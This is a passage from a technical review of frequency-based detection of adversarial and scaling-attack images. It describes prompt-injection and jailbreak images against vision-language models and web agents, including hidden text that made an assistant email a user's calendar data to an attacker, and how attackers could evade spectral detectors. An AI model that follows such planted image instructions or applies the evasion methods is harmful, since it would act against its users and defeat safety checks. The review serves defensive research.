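Removing the peaks weakens the attack when the attacker replaces the whole image. Copying every fourth pixel folds the large image's spectrum onto the small one's, so each coefficient of the shrunken image is the average of 16 coefficients of the large image, spaced 224 apart. The coefficients near zero frequency determine the brightness and broad shapes of the shrunken image. If the attacker erases 15 of the 16 contributions to these coefficients, only a sixteenth of the intended change to them remains. Consistent with this, the outputs became mixtures of the original and the target.

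The peaks are therefore hard to avoid. To change the broad shapes in the shrunken image, an attacker has to put power either at the predicted positions or at the centre of the spectrum, where it would make the target visible in the large image. The detectors fail because their measurements of the peaks are easy to distort. Decoys defeat peak distance but leave the original peaks in place, so peak spectrum might still find them. The paper tested each countermeasure only against the detector it was designed for, so how difficult it is to evade both at once is unknown. For a small box, however, removing the peaks had almost no drawback for the attacker.

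Spatial detectors should be harder to evade. One of them shrinks the image, enlarges it and compares the result with the original. For an attack to succeed, the target must appear in the shrunken image, and enlarging that image cannot hide the target because enlarging algorithms use every pixel. To evade the clean filter, an attacker would also have to change the neighbouring pixels, which would make the target visible in the full-size image.

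Quiring and colleagues support this half of the comparison mostly by argument. They ran no new adaptive attacks on the spatial detectors, relying instead on the 2020 tests of the filters and an inspection of the enlarging code. They also concede that an attacker might evade the patch detectors by spreading a backdoor over several patches. They recommend combining frequency and spatial detectors.

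### Prevention by averaging every pixel

Area scaling prevents the basic attack. It replaces each 4×4 block with the average of its 16 pixels, so changing one pixel shifts the result by only a sixteenth of that change. To produce the target, an attacker would have to shift the average of every block, and the target would then be visible in the large image.

The spectrum gives the same answer. Along one side of an 896-pixel image, averaging four neighbouring pixels multiplies a wave of u cycles by

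$$H(u)=\frac{\sin(4\pi u/896)}{4\sin(\pi u/896)}$$

This is zero at 224, 448 and 672, so area scaling removes exactly the waves at the predicted peaks. One coefficient away from a peak, about 0.5% of the wave's magnitude gets through.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues found that faint traces of an attack survived area scaling. The traces no longer produced the attacker's label, but they sometimes prevented the correct one. Area scaling is also slower and can blur details. The Pillow library's bilinear and bicubic algorithms are another option because they widen their windows as β grows. Participants in the user study always noticed attacks on these two algorithms.

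Prevention doesn't reveal attempted attacks. Detection is still useful for checking training images or protecting a product whose scaling code the operator can't change.

### Hidden instructions in deployed assistants

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the defence, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said no attacks had been reported. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that revealed written instructions when commercial AI systems shrank them. The technique worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and the AI agent Genspark. In the command-line demonstration, the hidden text made the assistant send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool was set to approve such actions without asking.

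The researchers first identified each system's scaling algorithm by sending it test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. For bicubic scaling, they then adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels in a dark part of the picture so that shrinking it turned the area red and left the instructions in black.

Trail of Bits did not test spectral detection. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the image that the model receives, and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions. A peak detector would have a reasonable chance of detecting this attack, because the changed pixels lie on a grid and the operator knows the target size. But the changes cover only part of the image, and the adaptive tests suggest that an attacker could hide the peaks.

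Two later attacks involve scaling but may not produce such peaks. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) started with random noise over the whole image and adjusted it according to the responses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model (which takes images and text). Using only 20 images, they report success rates of 87% and 91% for two search methods, although the abstract gives 84.5%. Success hardly varied with the scaling algorithm. The method doesn't restrict the changes to a grid, so the formula gives no reason to expect peaks. Zeeshan and Satti tested no detector and left the question to future work.

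In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to embed instructions in textured scenes such as foliage. When the images were shrunk from 512 to 64 pixels, four commercial models recovered the text from the smaller version but not the original in an average of 59% of cases. The average was 18% for images shrunk to 128 pixels and 7% for those shrunk to 224.

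Area scaling gave no protection in a separate test, where attacks succeeded 68% of the time without it and 67% with it. The text must therefore be in the coarse structure of the scene rather than in isolated pixels, so again there is no grid to produce peaks. Zhao and colleagues did not try a spectral detector. Their detector, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model reads in the full-size image with what it reads in nine smaller versions. It reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% after the attacker adapted once, without rejecting any of the 110 clean images.

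## Malicious images aimed at vision-language models

A vision-language model follows instructions, so an attacker can use an image to do more than cause a wrong label. In a jailbreak, the user supplies an image that makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants an image where the model will process it, such as on a web page or in a job application, and the model follows the attacker's instructions while doing a task for someone else.

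Both kinds of attack can use either an optimised perturbation or readable text, such as the instructions described in the previous section that appeared when software shrank an image. The difference matters for spectral detection because readable text need not contain unusual frequencies.

### Optimised perturbations and readable text

An optimised perturbation works much as it does against a classifier, except that the target is a sentence instead of a label. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer question q about image x with the words t₁ to t_r. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

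$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{k=1}^{r} \log p(t_k \mid x+\delta,\, q,\, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each word, given the words before it.

*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to protect privacy. Its tool, ImageProtector, perturbs a personal photograph so that a model refuses to answer questions about it. The tool averages the objective over many likely questions and minimises it with BIM, and it worked on six models with downloadable weights. BIM is one of the fixed-budget attacks that spectral methods detect well when the target is a classifier. ImageProtector changes only the target, so its perturbation may well leave the same kind of trace.

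Attacks that use readable text don't require access to the model's gradients. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions onto photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The instructions were to ignore the picture and output a fixed phrase. Twelve wordings in bright purple letters succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time.

To make the text less noticeable, the researchers then placed it on large, even areas such as pavement and made it 20 brightness steps lighter than the area's average colour. The best wording succeeded 64% of the time. Without the extra brightness it succeeded 18% of the time, and blending every letter into the pixels beneath it reduced success to 10% at most. An attacker therefore has to leave enough contrast for the model to read the text, which also makes it easier for people to notice.

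Text like this need not have the spectral signature of an optimised perturbation. Letters have sharp edges, like many objects in photographs, so their power falls off at high frequencies instead of staying level. They may also add little total power. For example, letters that cover 2% of an image and are 20 steps brighter than their background have about an eighth of the power of the ±8/255 coin-flip perturbation from the first section.

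Clean photographs also contain signs, labels and captions, so a spectral detector sensitive enough to flag faint text would probably flag many harmless images. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest text-recognition software as one defence. It fits this attack better than a spectral detector because it looks for the text that the model has to read.

### How DE-FIVE works

The most direct test of a spectral detector on these attacks is *DE-FIVE*, which Zhong, Sharma and colleagues released in June 2026. It combines a spectral score, which needs only the image, with a second score from the model's image encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. The procedure is as follows:

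1. Compute the DFT magnitude M of every wave in the image.
2. Divide the energy outside a circle of radius 8 around zero frequency by the energy inside it. This gives the high-to-low energy ratio.
3. Divide each magnitude by the sum of all magnitudes to get its share q, then compute the entropy score, which depends on how widely the magnitudes are spread.
4. Average the two results to get the spectral score:

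$$S_{\mathrm{DFT}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_{\mathrm{outside}} M^2}{\sum_{\mathrm{inside}} M^2} + \sum q \log q\right)$$

5. Run the image and 50 randomly masked copies through the encoder, and subtract the result for the intact image from the average for the copies.
6. Measure the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference for 32 known malicious images.
7. Add the two scores, with weight α on the spectral score and 1 − α on the similarity. A high total marks the image as malicious.

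The researchers tested it on prompt-injection and jailbreak images, all made with optimised perturbations. The table gives the AUROC for LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model.

| Score | Injection images | Jailbreak images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Entropy score | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Average of the two | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| Encoder similarity, 32 known malicious images | 92.2% | 92.9% |
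| Encoder similarity, 64 known malicious images | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Spectral score and encoder (32 images) combined | 95.4% | 95.2% |

The spectral score is clearly better than chance and varies little across the five kinds of injected instruction, from 86.2% to 86.7%. Another detector, based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, ranged from 62% to 93% on the same images. We would expect the spectral score to be this stable if it responds to the perturbation and not to the content of the instruction.

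Most of the combined detector's performance comes from the encoder. Adding the spectral score improved AUROC by about three points on injection images and two on jailbreak images. Doubling the number of known malicious images from 32 to 64 improved the encoder score by nearly as much.

Detection worked best when the spectral score had only 20% of the weight for injection images and 10% for jailbreak images. Zhong and colleagues chose these weights from the detection results themselves, which would normally inflate those results. The inflation is probably small here, because a weight of 10% for both attacks would have lowered the result on injection images by only 0.4 points. But with a weight of 30%, AUROC on jailbreak images fell to 91.1%, below that of the encoder alone.

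Even the combined detector would miss many attacks at a tolerable false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and malicious images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 87% catches about 23% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 95% catches about half. The paper reports only AUROC, so these detection rates are estimates.

### Two scores that pull in opposite directions

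DE-FIVE averages two quantities with very different scales. For the example photograph from the first section, with an average brightness of 0.5, the energy ratio is about 0.13 and the entropy score about −10. Detection depends on how much each quantity varies between images, so the entropy score may dominate by less than these numbers suggest. The weights in the combined detector have the same problem. Giving the spectral score a weight of 10% or 20% doesn't give it that share of the influence, because the encoder similarity can only lie between −1 and 1.

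Extra high-frequency content also raises the energy ratio but lowers the entropy score. The entropy score is 0 when one wave has all the magnitude and −log N when N waves share it equally, so it becomes more negative as the spectrum spreads out. Zhong and colleagues say it moves closer to zero instead, which is the reverse of what their formula implies.

In the example photograph, a flat perturbation of ±8/255 raises the energy ratio by about 0.0035 and lowers the entropy score by about 0.013, so averaging the two cancels part of the signal. Averaging can still help, as the table suggests, because it also cancels some of the variation between photographs. A highly textured photograph has a high energy ratio and a very negative entropy score even without an attack.

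The energy ratio is a weak detector partly because it counts zero frequency, which represents average brightness, as low frequency. The inner circle contains only about 0.4% of the waves in a 224-pixel image, and in the example photograph, zero frequency supplies 90% of the energy inside the circle. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the picture's brightness, and a dark photograph can have the same ratio as an attacked one.

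### Does the attack raise or lower high frequencies?

In DE-FIVE, Zhong and colleagues expect attacks to reduce high-frequency energy, whereas the usual hypothesis is that attacks increase it. They cite *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) as finding a pronounced loss of high frequencies in attacked images, but that paper does not report such a loss. It describes "strong, well localized signals" in the spectrum and cites Yin and colleagues for the observation that adversarial examples are not only a high-frequency phenomenon. For the claim that high frequencies usually decrease, DE-FIVE also cites a study about rating the quality of blurred and blocky images, which is a different subject.

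Zhong and colleagues cite a detector tuned to CNNs and apply its idea to vision-language models because, they say, these models' encoders resemble CNNs or hybrids. But LLaVA's encoder is a vision transformer. Transformers and CNNs can differ in the frequencies that fool them, and studies disagree about the direction of the difference (see the section on filtering experiments).

DE-FIVE's results do not show whether high-frequency energy rose or fell in the malicious images. If a higher value always indicates an attack, the ratio result means malicious images had relatively more energy outside the circle, and the entropy result means their spectra were more concentrated. Both could be true if the extra energy was at only a few frequencies. Alternatively, the researchers may have reversed the sign of one score when they computed its AUROC. Average spectra for the clean and malicious images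 would answer the question.

### Few clean images and no adaptive attack

The injection test compared 300 malicious images with only 25 clean ones. The imbalance does not bias AUROC, but having so few clean images makes it imprecise. By a standard approximation, the spectral score's AUROC of 86.5% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points. Each false alarm among the 25 clean images adds four percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so the test is too small to measure the detector's performance at a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers paired each image with 20 questions, but this does not make the spectral score's AUROC more precise, because the score does not use the question.

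The jailbreak test is more informative because it used 200 clean and 200 malicious images. The spectral score did about equally well on it. But the clean images came from ImageNet and the malicious ones from an attack program. If the program also resized or re-encoded the malicious images, the score could partly reflect that processing, as may have happened with FeatureLens.

Zhong and colleagues report no adaptive attack. The spectral score uses only DFT magnitudes, so a phase-only attack would leave it almost unchanged. The encoder score might still detect such an attack, but anyone with a copy of an open model could compute that score's gradients and include both scores in the optimisation.

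### Frequency changes that mislead vision-language models

*Same Answer, Different Representations* suggests that attackers don't need conspicuous frequencies to fool vision-language models, which would make spectral detectors less useful. Attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded about as often as those restricted to high frequencies, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In tests without an attacker, random noise in either band made the models' answers similarly unstable, and removing either band from the image also caused errors.

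*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports a much larger difference between bands for CLIP, a model that matches images with text and often serves as a vision-language model's encoder. Attacks on CLIP tended towards middle and high frequencies. Low-frequency perturbations needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency perturbations at 2/255, which is 64 times the power.

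The two findings are compatible if 8/255 is large enough for attacks in either band to succeed. However, they imply different answers to how much larger a perturbation must be to evade a spectral detector. An earlier section estimated that matching a photograph's spectrum would require a perturbation about 1.5 times as large, assuming the model was equally sensitive to all frequencies. If CLIP is far more sensitive to high frequencies, the attacker will need a greater increase, although even an eightfold increase from 2/255 gives 16/255, a limit that many studies use.

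The frequencies an attack depends on can also change during optimisation. *FORCE* (2025) removed one frequency band at a time from jailbreak images at different stages of the process. Between about 150 and 250 steps, the attack depended mainly on low frequencies. By step 750, removing only the third-highest band made it fail. A detector trained on fully optimised images might therefore miss an attack that stopped earlier, though these tests did not measure which frequencies looked unusual.

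In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues altered the frequency content of images without access to the model's gradients. They added sparse noise to part of an image's DFT, submitted several versions to the model, kept the one that moved its answer furthest in the desired direction, and repeated this up to five times. For one task, they asked Qwen2-VL-7B to rate from 0 to 10 how real an image looked, and changed only the outermost 15% of the frequency range.

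The ratings moved in the intended direction on all ten datasets, but not far. The average fell from 9.2 to 8.5 for photographs from the COCO dataset and rose from 6.5 to 7.2 for one set of generated outdoor scenes. Most of the model's yes-or-no judgements stayed the same. It judged 91.6% of the COCO photographs to be real before the attack and 91.0% afterwards. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10's tiny images, from 89.0% to 71.5%.

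To alter image captions, Vice and colleagues changed a narrow ring in the middle of the frequency range. They aimed for a caption whose CLIP similarity to the original was below 0.5, but average similarity stayed between 0.74 and 0.95. Captions for COCO photographs, which had averaged 35 tokens, became about 6 tokens shorter.

These results show that vision-language models are sensitive to changes people can hardly see, but not that such changes escape detection. A detector that averages power over rings could easily find noise confined to a narrow ring, and the researchers' plots show the altered band clearly in some images, especially generated ones.

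### An attack aimed at phase

In *Forbid Your Attention*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models depend more on magnitude or phase. They attacked four open models with three existing methods, then split each attacked image into its magnitudes and phases. Images that combined the attacked phases with the clean magnitudes fooled the models nearly as well as the complete attack, while the reverse combination did much worse.

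They also combined the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another. In 86% to 89% of cases, the models' answers matched the photograph that supplied the phases. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a vision transformer.

The researchers then designed an attack around this finding:

1. Set every DFT magnitude to one, keep the phases and transform back. The result shows mostly edges and outlines.
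2. Use an edge detector to select about a fifth of the pixels.
3. Change only those pixels, by up to 8/255, to make the model give the chosen answer.
4. During the optimisation, add an extra text prompt that makes the model harder to fool, so that the perturbation has to become stronger. The finished attack does not need this prompt.

On ImageNet photographs, the attack made six open models give the chosen answer 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 74% to 79% for the best earlier method. The researchers also adapted it to five closed models, all since superseded, using at most 100 queries per image. Success ranged from 49% on Gemini 2.0 to 57% on Claude 3.7.

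Most of the improvement came from choosing which pixels to change. On Qwen2-VL, restricting an ordinary attack to the selected pixels raised its success rate from 51% to 78%. As with Kim and colleagues' high-frequency phase attack on ResNet-50, the restriction must have helped the optimiser's search. Adding a term meant to encourage phase changes lowered the success rate slightly, to 76%. This may be because the formula for that term, as printed, penalises phase changes instead of rewarding them.

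Changing pixels near edges alters the magnitudes as well as the phases, so a magnitude-based detector could in principle respond to this attack, though probably only weakly. The attack's peak signal-to-noise ratio was 44.3 decibels, so even a flat perturbation of that strength would add only about 0.4% to the example photograph's power at 112 cycles. The changes are also at edges, where photographs already have strong high frequencies, so examining the image block by block might not help much.

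Liu, Dong and colleagues tried frequency filtering as a defence but did not test a spectral detector. Filtering reduced the attack's success on Qwen2-VL from 88% to 76%, so the perturbation's effect does not depend mainly on the frequencies that the filter removed.

### Transferable attacks on closed models

An attacker who cannot see inside a closed model can optimise an image on open models and hope that it also works on the closed one. Controlling the spectrum is a common way to make this more likely. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) lists attacks that vary the image's spectrum during optimisation, and others that filter or reweight the gradient by frequency, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on features specific to one model.

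It also cites early evidence that restricting perturbations to low frequencies improves transfer. Sharma and colleagues found no such improvement between normally trained classifiers, so the benefit probably depends on the models. If it holds for vision-language models, attackers would have a reason to avoid high frequencies even when no detector is in use. Detectors trained on standard PGD images would then face real attacks that differ from their training data. Nobody seems to have published a test of a spectral detector on these transferable attacks.

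### Detectors that use the model's responses

Other detectors use a model's response to the image. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses CLIP-style models to score how similar each image is to 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. The detector summarises the scores in 43 numbers, including measures of how strongly the image matches each category, whether related prompts get similar scores, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked.

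In static tests on three datasets and three models, the detector's AUROC ranged from 91% to almost 100%. When trained only on PGD, it still reached at least 90% on four other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, which spectral detectors have mostly failed to detect. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers used settings that push the image well past the decision boundary, which should produce larger perturbations than the minimal ones in earlier sections.

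Some of the tests were also easy. On TinyImageNet, one model's confidence in its top label alone reached at least 99.4% on every attack. The results on STL-10, another set of photographs, are better evidence for the response profile, because with the same model the profile reached 97% to 99% and confidence alone reached only 63% to 88%.

Unlike DE-FIVE, this study includes adaptive attacks. The researchers took the detector into account when generating new images, and compared the response profile with four detectors based on distances between image representations.

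| Attack | Response profile, CIFAR-10 | Response profile, STL-10 | Other four detectors, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.4% | 86.0% | 67.0–78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.6% | 81.4% | 64.8–76.2% |
| Pixel displacement | 76.9% | 84.1% | 61.7–71.1% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector remains substantially effective. It did better than the alternatives, but its average AUROC of 79% on CIFAR-10 would mean catching only about 12% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. The paper gives few details of the adaptive attack, so a stronger one could lower the figure. The study also tested only attacks meant to change a label, so it does not show whether the profile would detect jailbreaks or injected instructions.

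The response profile takes more computation than a spectral score. It took about 29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, five times as long as checking the model's confidence, because the encoder has to process the original and three altered copies. A Fourier transform doesn't require a model, so a spectral score could still be useful as an extra feature that takes little computation.

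### Images seen by web agents

Web agents, which browse sites and take actions for a user, process many images that outsiders control. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested image detectors in this setting on 2,022 malicious and 948 clean images. Some attacks added visible pop-ups, comments or forms to a page. Two others used perturbations that people can hardly see. One altered product photographs so that a captioning model would output the attacker's instructions, and the other, WebInject, altered the pixels of a whole page.

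The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged. GPT-4o classified each image as malicious or not. JailGuard alters an image in several ways and flags it if a model's descriptions of the versions differ too much. The CLIP classifier uses CLIP's representation of the image, and the fine-tuned LLaVA is a vision-language model that the researchers trained for the task. The combination flags an image if any detector does. It includes one detector that is not in the table, which flagged no images.

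| Detector | Pop-ups | Altered product photographs | WebInject pages | Clean product photographs | Clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| JailGuard | 8.3% | 13.1% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| CLIP classifier | 0% | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 57.9% | 9.4% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| All combined | 84.7% | 28.9% | 12.8% | 4.4% | 16.8% |

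The detectors could find visible manipulation but missed most optimised perturbations. Against WebInject, the combined detectors did worse than random guessing, flagging 12.8% of attacked pages and 16.8% of clean ones. Different thresholds would not have helped much, because the detectors that use one had an AUROC of only 52% to 61%.

A spectral detector might be useful against this kind of attack, because an optimised perturbation can leave a trace in the pixels even when the picture looks normal. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not include one, so it is unknown whether it would do better. DE-FIVE's 87% is a poor guide because a detector's results can change greatly between datasets. For example, JailGuard reached an AUROC of 88.5% on DE-FIVE's jailbreak images, but in WAInjectBench it flagged WebInject pages hardly more often than clean ones.

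Screenshots of web pages would also be difficult for a detector designed for photographs. They contain sharp letters, thin lines and large areas of uniform colour, so the difference between a screenshot's spectrum and a photograph's can be far larger than the change a perturbation makes. An operator would need to set the detection threshold using clean screenshots, probably separately for different kinds of page.

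False alarms accumulate as an agent takes more screenshots during a task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean screenshots and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 20 screenshots has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance is still 18%.

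## Effects of compression, resizing and cameras

Almost all the detector results so far come from images that passed straight from an attack program to the detector, so they do not show whether ordinary processing would remove the trace before it stopped the attack from working. *DE-FIVE*, for example, reports no test on compressed or resized images, although one attack it describes begins when a job applicant uploads a photograph to a cloud service.

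### What JPEG does to fine detail

A JPEG encoder works as follows:

1. Convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halve the resolution of the colour channels.
2. Cut each channel into 8×8 blocks and compute the DCT of each block.
3. Round each coefficient X to a multiple of an interval q, which is larger for finer detail: $\hat X = q\,\mathrm{round}(X/q)$.
4. Store the multiples.

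At quality 75, the standard brightness table has an interval of 8 for a block's average and 50 for its finest checkerboard. In a greyscale image, the ±8/255 coin-flip perturbation from the first section changes every coefficient by about 8. In a block of clear sky with no fine detail of its own, the change to the checkerboard coefficient rounds to zero unless it exceeds 25, which happens in fewer than one block in 500. At quality 90 the interval is 20, and about a fifth of these changes survive. Low-frequency changes survive much more often because their intervals are smaller.

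In textured blocks, by contrast, the perturbation can change how a coefficient rounds. For example, a coefficient of 24 rounds to 0 at quality 75, but if the attack raises it to 26, it rounds to 50. JPEG therefore erases the perturbation mainly in smooth areas, where it stands out most. Elsewhere, JPEG turns the perturbation into rounding errors much like those in any compressed photograph.

Compression also leaves its own marks. *FAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, attributes one detector's failure at quality 50 to visible 8×8 blocks. Such blocks can produce regular peaks at multiples of 28 cycles in a 224-pixel image. Shrinking a compressed 896-pixel photograph to 224 pixels leaves the block edges 2 pixels apart, which moves their peak to 112 cycles, the top of the range, where many detectors look for attacks.

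### Resizing and rounding

Shrinking an image removes the frequencies that the smaller grid cannot represent. Halving the width of the photograph in the worked example leaves 56 cycles as the highest frequency along a side. At that frequency, the flat ±8/255 perturbation adds about 3% to the power, compared with 12% at 112 cycles.

An attacker who knows about the resizing can keep the perturbation at full strength. If software shrinks the image by averaging each 2×2 block, all four pixels have the same effect on the model, so FGSM moves them in the same direction. The shrunken image then keeps the full change of ε, and the perturbation in the large image is coarser, with less power at the highest frequencies.

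Saving an image rounds it to 256 brightness levels, which removes perturbations that are too small. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz and colleagues call budgets below 0.5/255 unrealistic for this reason. Without rounding, AutoAttack at 0.5/255 fooled an ImageNet model on 96.9% of images, and the spectral detector did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on only 12.3% of images.

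A pixel in the image file must change by at least one level, but resizing can produce smaller changes in the model's input. For example, if software averages 4×4 blocks and keeps fractions, an attacker can raise four of the 16 pixels by one level each to change the average by a quarter of a level.

### JPEG as a defence

Researchers first studied JPEG compression as a defense against attacks. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM and then compressed them at quality 75. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the attack reduced the average probability of the model's original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression restored it to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression hardly helped.

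To test whether any disturbance of the same size would work, they also shuffled the positions of the pixel changes JPEG had made and added them to the attacked images. The original label's probability fell even further. The benefit therefore depends on which changes JPEG makes, not just on how much it alters the image.

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found that DeepFool's success on CIFAR-10 dropped steeply even at quality 100, where JPEG discards very little. A DeepFool image lies just across the decision boundary, so a tiny disturbance can move it back. Stronger compression helped up to a point, but beyond that the attacks' success rate rose again, perhaps because JPEG's own artefacts caused misclassifications.

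*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks made before and after compression. On CIFAR-100, FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.9%. When the images were compressed before the attack, accuracy fell to 8.5%. The paper's title overstates this second effect. One of its tables lists 10.0% for FGSM without compression at the same perturbation budget, so compression made the attack only slightly stronger.

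The order of processing still matters for detection. If an attacker adds the perturbation last and saves the image in a lossless format such as PNG, the whole perturbation survives, and its trace reaches the detector unless the receiving service compresses the image again.

JPEG-based defences do poorly when attackers plan for them. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack defeated compression at quality 75. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* tests FD-JPEG, which changes JPEG's rounding to remove perturbations, against attackers who account for it. An adversarially trained object detector scored 93% to 94% on average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, against two barely visible attacks. Adding FD-JPEG reduced this to about 84%.

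Optimising an attack to survive compression can also move it away from the frequencies that detectors usually check. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) alters personal photographs to make it harder for others to train a deepfake generator on them. In its published example, the perturbation lies mostly at low and middle frequencies and keeps its structure after JPEG compression at qualities 75 and 50. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is 32.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 6/255, so the perturbation is not especially faint.

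Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) report in *SteeringFrames* that compression strong enough to suppress their compression-resistant attack on vision-language models also reduces accuracy on clean images.

### Survival and detection

Few studies measure both whether an attack survives compression and whether a spectral detector finds it. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured both in *How stealthy is stealthy?* for four attacks that use only a model's confidence scores. For each attack, they altered 150 cat photographs to make a classifier label them "dog", with a perturbation budget of about 25/255. They counted an attack as surviving JPEG compression if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. The detector was a classifier trained on DCT spectra.

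| Attack | Confidence fell by less than 0.3 | Survived JPEG | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.3% | 18.7% | 50% |
| Square Attack | 26.7% | 15.3% | 96% |
| SimBA | 4.0% | 2.0% | 63% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.7% | 1.3% | 73% |

Panebianco and colleagues' ECLIPSE attack blurs its gradient estimate before changing the image. The resulting coarse pattern withstood compression better than those of the other attacks, and the detector could not distinguish the altered images from clean ones. Square Attack's large squares survived compression almost as often, but the detector found nearly all of them, so an attack can withstand JPEG and still have an obvious spectrum.

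Even low-frequency perturbations may not survive compression. SimBA-DCT mainly changes low frequencies, yet compression stopped almost all of its adversarial images from working. Its changes may have been too small to survive the rounding, or the attack may have stopped too close to the decision boundary.

The first column makes ECLIPSE look stronger than it is. The attack stops once confidence in "dog" exceeds 0.5, so a drop of 0.3 could leave it near 0.2, which may not be enough for "dog" to remain the top label. The detector also appears to have received only uncompressed images, so we don't know whether Square Attack's spectral trace remained in the images that survived JPEG compression. Panebianco and colleagues mention resizing as a common operation but tested only JPEG.

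A related study, *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), describes backdoor patterns, called triggers, that still work after compression. A detector trained on the Fourier magnitudes of one trigger recognised some images containing it. The detector did worse on a coarser version of the trigger and performed close to chance on a different attack.

Detectors of AI-generated images provide indirect evidence, because many of them also depend on fine detail. *DailyBench* (2026) tested such detectors at JPEG qualities of 90, 75 and 50. Most got worse as compression increased, but one stayed accurate at all three.

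*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies attacks that alter generated images so that detectors accept them as real. Compression at quality 90 made three detectors slightly more accurate on these images because it damaged the perturbations. Stronger compression harmed the detectors more than it harmed the attack, and the detectors generally still misclassified the altered images.

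The type of error a detector makes can depend on the file format, so testing it on only one format could miss the errors caused by another. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) found that ordinary JPEG made deepfakes look genuine to detectors, while JPEG AI, a newer format based on neural networks, made genuine images look fake.

### Learning file history instead of the attack

If clean training images come from JPEG files and attacked ones do not, a detector can score well by recognising JPEG compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) documented this problem in the detection of AI-generated images. It examined GenImage, a dataset whose real photographs were JPEGs and whose generated images were uncompressed. Detectors trained on the dataset classified many more of the generated images as real after JPEG compression, even at quality 95.

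They then tested the detector on real photographs that had never been compressed. It recognised only 80.4% as real, a false-alarm rate of nearly 20%. When they compressed the photographs at quality 60, it recognised all of them as real.

The same bias can make compression seem helpful. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector's AUROC rose after compressing every GenImage picture at quality 50. The real photographs had already lost detail to JPEG, so compressing them again initially changed them less than it changed the generated images. Correcting for file format didn't change the ranking of detectors, but it did change the trend under compression, which is what a robustness test measures. For images from the BigGAN generator, detection still improved after the correction, from 87.9% to 97.9%. The paper attributes this to how BigGAN's enlarged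 low-resolution images respond to compression.

Research on adversarial perturbations has a similar weakness. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that datasets such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files, and that even random changes to pixels almost certainly result in an image that JPEG compression could not have produced. A detector could therefore learn to look for broken JPEG structure. The attack would have broken that structure, but compressing the image again would restore it. A clean photograph that was never compressed would also lack it.

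Resizing before the attack reduces this risk because it disrupts the 8×8 JPEG grid. A better safeguard is to give clean and attacked images the same final compression and to include clean images that were never JPEGs. Nobody seems to have published an audit of spectral detectors for adversarial perturbations with these controls.

### Noisy, sharpened and textured photographs

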